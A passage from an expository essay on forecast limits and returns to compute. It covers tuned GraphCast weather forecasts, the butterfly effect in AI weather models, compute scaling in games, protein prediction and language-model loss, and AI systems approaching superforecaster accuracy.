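Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, and tuned each one over a 14-day forecast. After ten days, the squared error was 86% lower on average than in the untuned forecasts, which means the typical error was about 63% lower. The smallest reduction in squared error was 77%.

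For 61 of the start times, they tuned over 32 days. They scored these forecasts by anomaly correlation, which measures how closely the predicted pattern of departures from normal matches the real one. A perfect match scores 1, and meteorologists usually call a forecast useful if it scores at least 0.6. For air pressure patterns about 5 km up, the tuned forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

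### What the existence proof establishes

The tuned forecasts used the weather they were supposed to predict. A forecaster on 1 January has only the observations up to that day, but the tuned state for 1 January also contains information about the following weeks. The accuracy of the tuned forecasts therefore doesn't show how much error is irreducible for a forecaster without that information. Vonich and Hakim present their result as proof that good starting states exist, but nobody yet knows how to find them in real time.

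In a chaotic system, someone who already knows the outcome may be able to reproduce it by slightly changing the starting point, even if nobody could have predicted it. For example, suppose a lottery chooses the value that x should have after 30 steps of the earlier rule, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Nobody could have predicted the lottery, but someone who knows the result can always find a number within two billionths of any given start that leads to exactly that value.

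GraphCast's test was much harder than this, because each start had to match 56 successive weather maps of the whole globe. No starting number for the simple rule would reproduce 56 lottery draws in a row. The experiment had a lot of freedom, with about ten million starting values to adjust, but the 14-day sequence it had to match contained 28 times as many values. Its success is good evidence that GraphCast has learned much of how large weather systems behave.

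The 33-day figure is less impressive as a test of prediction because the forecasts were tuned on the first 32 of those days. The forecasts tuned on only 14 days are a partial check, and they stayed better than the untuned ones until about day 30, more than two weeks after the tuning data ended. But on day 14 they were still roughly as accurate as an ordinary forecast is on day five, so we would expect them to keep some skill for another week or more.

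Finding such a state without hindsight looks extremely difficult. In a twin experiment with GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim found that errors doubled about once a day from day 3 onwards. At that rate, an error would grow more than 100-million-fold between day 3 and day 30, so a forecaster would need an extremely precise starting state, at least for the fastest-growing patterns. Vonich and Hakim also needed more precise arithmetic to tune the starting state for forecasts beyond two weeks, using about 16 significant digits because about seven were too few.

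### Better weather data or a corrected model

The tuning could have improved the forecasts in two ways. It may have corrected errors in ERA5's estimate of the starting state, and it may have compensated for faults in GraphCast itself. For example, if GraphCast always moved storms eastward too slowly, starting them slightly too far east would improve its forecasts even if ERA5 had their positions right. In a model without that fault, the same change would make the forecast worse.

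To tell these apart, Vonich and Hakim gave the 732 tuned states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Four days into the forecast, its squared error had fallen by 21%, the largest improvement at any point, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts became worse. The benefit had transferred much better in a single case they tested earlier, the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, where tuning improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecast about as much as GraphCast's.

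In the larger test, the share of the improvement that came from better weather data could be higher or lower than a third. Pangu could use only part of each tuned state, because it takes one map while GraphCast takes two, six hours apart, and it has no input for vertical air movement or rainfall. The 21% figure therefore probably understates the real correction. But both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its faults, so a change that helps both isn't necessarily a correction to the weather data.

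On average, the changes strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements indicate that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak, so the strengthening probably corrected a real error. But adding only the average change to every starting state reduced the forecast error by 1 to 2%. Nearly all of the benefit came from adjustments specific to each date, which are much harder to check.

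### AI models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast, like Pangu in the test that Palmer described, may also be the wrong kind of model for measuring the atmosphere's limit. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that starting errors in AI forecasts grew at about the same rate however small they were. In such a model, as in simple chaos, reducing the starting errors would extend the forecast horizon without limit.

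In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) repeated the test with six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu. They started each model from five states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty. For comparison, they ran the same test on ICON, a physics-based German model, with boxes as small as 2.5 km.

In ICON, the tiny differences grew quickly in storms and heavy rain, spread outwards and changed the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. If errors had grown only at the rate α in the earlier formula, starting with such small differences would have extended today's forecast horizon by about 20 days. This supports the idea that further gains in precision soon stop improving forecasts.

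None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour in a physically realistic way. Some showed no fast early growth. In others, the fast growth came from numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the same model on a different type of processor. The four models in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) spread errors to larger scales, as described earlier, but they also did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors well.

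This weakens the case for a month-long horizon, because Vonich and Hakim found it in a model that lacks the process thought to set the two-week limit. They argue instead that small eddies may affect large weather systems only weakly, since a model without rapid small-scale growth can follow the real weather for a month. That is possible, but the use of hindsight makes it hard to tell, because a model that is too orderly can still match past weather if someone adjusts its starting state carefully enough.

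The missing effect matters little for current forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that error growth from the smallest scales becomes the main problem only when errors in the starting conditions fall to about a tenth of their current size.

### Forecasting better with less detail

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer one explanation for both the missing butterfly effect and the accuracy of AI forecasts. AI models learn from coarse-grained data. ERA5 leaves out small eddies and individual clouds, and most models are trained on atmospheric states 6 to 24 hours apart. The models can learn the average effect of the small scales on the large ones without simulating the small scales, and so avoid the fast error growth that small scales cause.

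The team tested this in a version of Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere, with eight slow variables representing large weather patterns and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. They trained neural networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. One was trained on only the slow variables, at fairly long intervals, and another on all the variables at every step of the simulation.

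The network with complete data was about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables. Very small errors in its forecasts also grew rapidly, much as they do in the toy atmosphere. In the network with the least detail, very small errors in the slow variables grew about one-eighth as fast as in the toy atmosphere.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same trade-off in Pangu, a real forecasting model. Its developers trained four versions, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasts stayed above the 0.6 standard for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. With the 1-hour steps, small errors also grew in a way that looked more like the butterfly effect.

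The Pangu result may have a simpler explanation, which is that each forecast step adds a small error. A nine-day forecast takes nine 24-hour steps, while a two-day forecast takes 48 hourly ones. Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, found that a small network that forecast the chosen date directly did much better than one that reached it through many short steps. According to Selz and Craig, Pangu's short-step versions were only meant to fill the gaps between longer steps.

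The toy atmosphere helps separate these explanations. Even with the shortest time step, networks given only the slow variables did not show the butterfly effect, but the effect appeared when the team added the fast variables. The number of steps can't account for that difference. Both causes may affect Pangu's forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that Pangu's hourly version shows the true butterfly effect. They also excluded the polar regions from their main measurement of error growth because the hourly version's forecasts could become unphysical there.

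### Predicting the past

In the same study, the team also trained AI models to run the weather backwards. This should be almost impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, so many slightly different pasts lead to nearly the same present. When heat spreads along a metal bar, for example, a temperature ripple with wavenumber k shrinks in proportion to e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how easily heat flows. In reverse, the ripple grows in proportion to e^(κk²t). The finest ripples grow fastest, so a tiny measurement error soon overwhelms the calculation.

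When the team ran the toy atmosphere's equations backwards, the values grew out of control almost immediately. Yet a network trained on ERA5 could usefully predict weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a similar network that predicted forwards. In the toy atmosphere, networks trained only on the slow variables could also predict the past, but those trained on complete data failed much as the equations had. The AI weather models therefore seem to have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

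### Limits that apply to one method

Some supposed limits on forecasting were limits of a particular method. Before neural networks, the obvious way to forecast from past data was to find an earlier day with almost the same weather and assume the weather would develop the same way again. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a 1994 estimate that a forecaster would need about 10³⁰ years of records to find a close enough match. AI models now rival the best physics-based forecasts after training on about 40 years of data.

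The estimate may have been right for matching whole weather maps, but neural networks don't need a matching map. They learn a general rule for how the weather changes over a short period, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. Coarse-grained data also make the rule easier to learn. Adding computers in 1994 would have done little to improve map matching, because the method required far more past weather data than anyone had recorded.

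Similarly, increasing a physics-based model's resolution by using smaller boxes usually improves its forecasts, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the gains for large weather systems diminish, partly because the newly visible small scales bring fast-growing errors. This limits what modellers can gain by using more compute to add detail, but it need not limit what they gain by using it to train a network that leaves the detail out.

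The two-week limit is harder to dismiss in this way. If small eddies change large weather systems within two weeks, no method can make exact forecasts beyond that without knowing what the eddies are doing. A model that leaves them out avoids simulating them wrongly, but it still lacks that information. Slow error growth inside a model therefore doesn't show that its forecasts stay close to reality for longer. Pangu's 24-hour version shows no sign of a finite horizon in twin experiments, yet its forecasts stopped being useful after 9.3 days.

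To challenge the limit convincingly, forecasts would have to predict individual weather systems well beyond two weeks, using only observations available when the forecasts were made. Vonich and Hakim have shown that their model could follow such systems from the right initial conditions, but not that anyone can find those conditions in time to make a forecast.

AI forecasting also still depends on physics-based models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* explains that these models help produce the records that AI models learn from and, in most cases, the starting states for their forecasts. Running a trained AI model takes little computation, not counting what the physics-based models used.

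### Record-breaking weather

The strongest reason to keep physics-based models is their performance on events without a close precedent. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* warns that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes absent from their training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues likewise list such "gray swan" events among the known failures of AI forecasting, citing a 2026 paper by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues in which physics-based models outperformed AI models on record-breaking extremes.

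One reason is that a network learns from examples, and a record-breaking event lies outside them. The laws of physics still apply to such an event, so a model that solves the physical equations has a better basis for predicting it. But research on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 suggests that AI models can sometimes predict a local record by learning from similar storms elsewhere.

Training a model to minimise squared error can also make it underestimate extremes. Suppose a storm will bring an extra 20 metres per second of wind to one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time. Otherwise it is wrong by 20 at both towns, a total squared error of 800, so its average is 400. A forecast of an extra 10 at both towns always has a total squared error of 200. Training therefore favours the second forecast, although it is wrong for both towns and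 shows only half the storm's extra wind at either.

Newer AI models avoid some of this smoothing by producing many sharp forecasts instead of one compromise forecast. But ERA5 shows many tropical cyclones as weaker than they were, and models can't learn a storm's true strength from data that understate it. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, both Pangu and GenCast, one of these newer models, predicted broadly realistic tracks for the first few days but predicted the storm's intensity poorly. A small statistical model, trained to estimate intensity from the surrounding weather in the AI forecasts, recovered much of the missing skill.

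That correction worked because the large-scale forecast still contained useful information about the storm. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open whether coarse-graining also causes the failures on record-breaking events. If it does, coarse-graining would remove information that forecasters need for the most dangerous weather even as it makes everyday forecasts more accurate, and a better average score could hide the loss.

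## How accuracy has risen with computing power

Simulations can suggest where a limit lies, but we need historical records to measure how much extra compute has improved performance in practice. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records for two games and three practical fields. For each of the five, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The slope is the gain associated with each tenfold increase in compute. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

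| Field | Measure | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go programs | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Average error | 22 | 0.33°F (0.18°C) less error | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | Match with the measured structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
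| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

For temperature forecasts four to seven days ahead, the gain per tenfold increase was almost the same, at 0.30 to 0.36°F.

These are the logarithmic returns described in the first section, since each gain of the same size took ten times as much compute as the one before. Progress stayed steady because compute grew exponentially, by about 38% a year in chess and 50% a year in weather forecasting, while the price of each operation fell.

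The protein and oil results are much weaker than the others. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein structure but could extract compute figures from only five. With so little data, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2 to 11 points. In oil exploration, BP's compute grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, this would have raised the success rate by about 230 points. That figure is plausible only because the analysis also estimates that the success rate fell by 14 points a year as companies used up the easy sites. Two large trends that mostly cancel out are difficult to estimate, and the team had to drop three other oil companies because their data were too sparse or unreliable.

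### What the regression cannot separate

Chess ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, while compute rose by 0.14 powers of ten a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 269 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the regression's estimate of 242. The regression therefore does little more than compare two upward trends.

If better algorithms had supplied 20 of those 37.6 points each year, compute would have supplied only 17.6, or about 126 points per tenfold increase. But if the algorithms improved as steadily as the hardware, the fitted line would look exactly the same and would still explain 88% of the variation. The same would be true if some of the gain came from anything else that grew along with compute, such as training data or the number of weather satellites.

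Algorithms clearly mattered. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions per second, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Thompson and colleagues cite a later test which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. In Go, the typical program was about 400 points above or below the line, a gap equivalent to as much as a 40-fold difference in compute. In chess, compute is measured in positions examined per second, so gains from faster code are also counted as gains from hardware.

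Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of compute directly. The US weather agency, NOAA, can let a forecast run for twice the usual time and see whether it improves before paying for a faster computer. Deep Blue's designers estimated that a tenfold increase in speed was worth 200 points. This is good evidence that compute improves performance by itself. But such tests keep the method fixed and cover a fairly small range of compute, while the historical record covers growth by many powers of ten, over a period when the methods also changed. Thompson and colleagues accept that their estimates implicitly include the effect of the new algorithms that programmers needed to make use of faster machines.

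### Whether returns diminish depends on the scale

An Elo rating predicts results between players. If one player's rating is d points higher, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 242 this is 0.80. A program with ten times the compute should therefore score about 80% against the older version, whether the older version plays like a beginner or a world champion. (Thompson and colleagues converted the Go ratings from traditional ranks, so 246 points in Go may not correspond to exactly the same score.) Measured this way, each tenfold increase in compute brings as large a gain as the last, so each extra operation brings a smaller one.

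Elo is a log-odds scale. A score of 80% means odds of four to one, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by four, and the odds grow roughly as compute to the power 0.6. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the ratings themselves and got an exponent of only 0.05, which they present as a very low return. That exponent means little, because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent but not the prediction for any game.

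*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes a simple model of how such returns could arise. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the opponent's compute draws two-thirds of all the numbers and so wins two-thirds of the time. The odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' compute, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points. The gain in chess has been smaller. In Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, Jones measured about 500 points.

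The gap between a leading developer's AI systems and a rival's can close on one scale while widening on another. Suppose the leader's compute grows tenfold every two years and the rival's every four. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap must eventually close on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly. But if each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding the same number of Elo points, the gap in Elo widens forever.

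### Near perfect play

In chess, the gains can't continue forever. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, two nearly perfect programs would draw almost every game, however much more compute one had.

Draws already narrow the rating gaps between strong chess programs. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 26 times as often as it lost, but its overall score was 57%, which is a rating advantage of only about 52 points. If draws were excluded, the advantage would be about 565 points. Organisers of computer chess championships now start games from unbalanced positions so that fewer end in draws.

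Playing strength can reach a ceiling even in a game that cannot end in a draw, such as Hex. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared them with a program that plays perfectly on those boards. On each board, the best ratings rose by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in training compute, then levelled off at perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. More search during the game could also replace training. A network with a tenth of the training compute could play as well if it searched 15 times as much.

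Ratings in Hex rose in nearly a straight line until they were close to the ceiling, so a long straight-line rise, like the one in chess, is poor evidence that a ceiling is far away.

Performance can also level off well below perfect play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that learned by playing against itself and almost stopped improving about 400 rating points below the 2021 version of Stockfish. The paper estimates that longer training might add tens of points but not hundreds. It recommends trying a larger network, deeper search during training, or a better supply of practice games. Stockfish was already stronger, so the plateau was a limit of one training method.

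### Weather forecasts before and after AI

In 2015 the meteorologists Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

The NOAA record shows a similar pace. According to the fitted lines, each extra day of lead time adds about half a degree Fahrenheit to the error. Each decade, compute grew about 60-fold and the error fell by 0.6°F, equivalent to slightly more than one day of lead time. Each extra day of useful forecast therefore came with about 30 times as much compute, although better observations and methods also contributed to the improvement.

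Much of the compute went into finer detail. ECMWF's grid boxes shrank from 210 km wide in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. If the time step shrank in proportion, this alone required about 13,000 times as much compute. Running an ensemble instead of a single forecast multiplied the compute required by another 50 or more.

The straight line for temperature can't continue indefinitely either. NOAA's three-day forecasts were off by an average of 3.0°F in 2017, down from 5.8°F in 1972. If the error kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, nine more increases would bring it to zero, but measurement errors and chaos make that impossible.

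In 2023 Google DeepMind's AI model GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single specialised chip. ECMWF has used its own AI model for routine forecasts since February 2025, and says it uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics-based model.

*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* explains why AI models need less computing power than physics-based ones. A physics-based model has to calculate every variable its equations need, and it moves forward only a few minutes per step. An AI model can be limited to the variables and resolution people want, and it typically moves forward 6 to 12 hours per step.

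The older record is therefore a poor guide to how much compute an AI forecast needs. On a graph of error against compute per forecast, meteorologists moved slowly along one curve for decades, and the AI models then started a new curve at far less compute. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the models and produce their training data, but developers do that work once and can spread it over a very large number of forecasts.

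### How AlphaFold broke the trend in protein prediction

A protein is a chain of units that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Every two years, research teams test their prediction methods on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the hardest category, where no known structure is similar enough to serve as a template, the best team's typical score was about 40 out of 100 or lower from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

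More computing power had been available before then. From 2005, thousands of volunteers lent their home computers to Rosetta@home, a project that searched for a protein's shape by trying huge numbers of possible folds. But scores in the hardest category stayed low for another decade.

AlphaFold 2 avoided most of that search. It compared a protein with related proteins from other species, because two units that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact. Its neural network had learned from about 170,000 known structures how to turn such clues into a shape. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, far less computing power than the largest language models of the same year needed.

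We can't use the figure of 6.7 points per tenfold increase to work out how much of this jump came from compute, because both versions of AlphaFold are among the study's five data points and the line already includes the change of method. If that figure were the effect of compute alone, going from 40 to 87 would have taken about ten million times as much compute.

AlphaFold and the AI weather models depended on data that others had spent decades collecting. A field without such data may have no similar shortcut, even if its existing methods have hardly improved for years.

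### The scaling law for language models

Researchers have measured how error changes with compute in much more detail for language models. A language model reads some text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Its overall loss L is the average over many tokens.

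Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the error from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the error from its limited training. E is what would remain if both were unlimited. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text. In the terms used earlier, it would be the irreducible error of a forecaster who knows only the preceding text.

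| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The second row corrects the original formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that the cause was a poorly chosen setting, which had made their fitting program stop too early. Their stated margins of error were also far too narrow, since justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

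### A tenfold increase, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With the corrected values, the formula predicts a loss of

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times the compute allows a model about 3.2 times as large with about 3.2 times as much text. The predicted loss becomes

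1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.921

A tenfold increase in compute has lowered the loss by 0.053, or 2.7%. A second tenfold increase would lower it by a further 0.035, and a third by 0.023. The reductions get smaller, but each one removes about a third of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor.

That share depends on the estimate of the floor. The corrected fit puts Chinchilla's loss 0.16 above the floor. The original fit put it 0.23 above, so a curve-fitting mistake had made the remaining room for improvement look nearly 50% larger.

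### How well researchers know the floor

Later work has not settled the value of E. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted 217 of the smaller runs and got values of 1.89 to 1.91. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for formulas that matched the data from four sets of training runs, including the results Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended these formulas to 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

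The form of the equation may also be wrong. Adding separate terms for N and D implies that a larger model gains no more from extra text than a smaller one does. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models do gain more, and they raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power to allow for this. The change cut the average error in predicting the loss of much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7% in their own training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in another team's. An error of 5% is serious because only about 8% of Chinchilla's loss was above the floor. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) argues that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the standard law predicts.

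Newer models may be close to the floor, at least for short passages. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte of text from the losses of published models given up to 512 bytes of context. The best of them, Kimi K2, reached 0.638, about 7% higher. The estimate is far from certain, because the paper also repeats its analysis with the floor set almost exactly at Kimi K2's loss.

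Even a perfect fit would not give a floor for language in general. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, point out that natural language has no true underlying probabilities from which to calculate an entropy. They got an E of 2.80 from small networks with a context of only 100 tokens. Their text and tokens differed from Chinchilla's, so the two values aren't directly comparable, but the short context probably explains some of the difference. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law towards a limit as the context grows.

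More information can therefore lower the floor, as it did for the rain forecasts in the first section. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides E into a part that extra context can remove and a part that it can't. For example, nobody can predict the name after "Dear" in a letter from that word alone, but someone with the earlier correspondence usually can. Even that person may be unable to predict whether the writer will end with "Best wishes" or "Kind regards".

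The fitted E can also include results that only look like noise, as with the pseudorandom generator. For example, if a text gives two very long numbers and then their product, the product can look like noise to a network that can't do the multiplication in the time it has for each token.

### Why a floor on next-word error is not a floor on usefulness

Most of the remaining error has little to do with the quality of an answer. A model that can't predict whether a writer will choose "big" or "large" is no less useful, because either word will do. But a few tokens can matter a great deal. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is the result of a difficult step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only (ln 9)/1,000, or about 0.002, a small fraction of the 0.053 that the formula gives for a tenfold increase in compute.

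A small drop in loss can accompany a much larger drop in errors, as Chinchilla shows. It used the same amount of training compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. The corrected formula predicts a loss only 1.3% lower than Gopher's. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 32.5% of answers wrong, compared with about 40% for Gopher.

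Small differences also add up over long tasks. Fogelson and colleagues use a simple model in which a task succeeds only if T tokens in a row are right. If L′ is the loss above the floor, the chance of success is about e^(−L′T), so the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success is proportional to 1/L′. When a tenfold increase in compute cuts L′ by a third, the model can handle tasks 1.5 times as long, and this length grows without limit as L′ approaches zero. In real tasks, many mistakes are harmless or easy to correct, but there can also be steps that a model would still get wrong however much more text it trained on.

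Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a better model makes little difference once the success rate is near 100%. The second wants to hand the AI the longest possible project, and keeps benefiting from improvements that the first would hardly notice.

Next-token loss measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, which is often different from doing the task well. A model trained on amateur chess games can't predict every blunder, so its loss has a floor, but that floor doesn't limit how well a program can play. Developers now also train language models by rewarding correct answers to math and programming problems. E doesn't limit success there, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, however unpredictable its wording.

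## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Nobody can rerun an election from a slightly different starting state, so politics and business have no equivalent of the weather experiments. Instead, researchers give many forecasters the same questions, wait for the outcomes and see how much better the best forecasters do than the rest. This can prove that a certain accuracy is possible, but it can't rule out a higher one.

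From 2011, Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency had set up. They called the top 2% each year superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

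In a simple chaotic system, better measurement adds a fixed number of days to the horizon. Here, better forecasters had a horizon five times as long, but that may not require a large gain in accuracy. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, so if accuracy falls by the same small amount each time the lead time doubles, a small advantage in accuracy extends the horizon by many months.

The result still counts against the strongest version of Barak and Edelman's argument, because skill clearly helped at 300 days. It is much weaker evidence about a strategy that takes ten years.

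Some of the advantage came from how superforecasters worked. In the tournaments, teams did better than individuals, and people who revised their forecasts often, in small steps, were more accurate. Frequent revision helps partly because it brings in newer information.

### How AI forecasters caught up

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Mellers advises, runs a contest called ForecastBench. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are about data series, for example whether an inflation measure will have risen by a given date. The rest come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Forecasters often answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty.

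In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. GPT-4, from two years earlier, had scored 0.131. The best AI score was improving by about 0.016 a year, and extrapolating that trend gave parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Developers were multiplying their training compute over this period, so a steady yearly gain suggests roughly logarithmic returns to compute, although methods improved too. This linear trend can't last, since it would reach a perfect score in about six years.

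AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than the central projection. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no AI had done before. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. On an early leaderboard that covers only the data-series questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

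The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with people more directly. Each season it pits a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, against ten professional forecasters, the Pros, on the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below converts the average score into a percentage, as if every question were of this kind.

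| Season | Bots' average score | Extra probability the Pros gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters were still human, since four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

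AI systems then took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, the first time one had won. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that it took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the bots of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. This could mean extra engineering adds little once everyone can use the same language models. But the Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best.

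### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim that AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in people staying ahead. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

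Good Judgment's main objection is that the institute keeps comparing newer AI systems with superforecasters' predictions it last collected in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment also complains that many of the questions are unlike those that real decision-makers ask.

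The institute concedes that AI systems and superforecasters answered different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It also warns that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and says they are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The Metaculus contest avoids most of these problems. Its Pros forecast in the same season as the bots, had three days for each question, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human baseline up to date, and noted that the Pros had won every contest by a large margin. But it wrote this in July, before *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the close spring result.

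Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market prices matched the market but didn't beat it. By contrast, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025, when market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the cut came. One such success is weak evidence. Moving a forecast from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't, so the move improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 96%.

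### Why parity does not locate a ceiling

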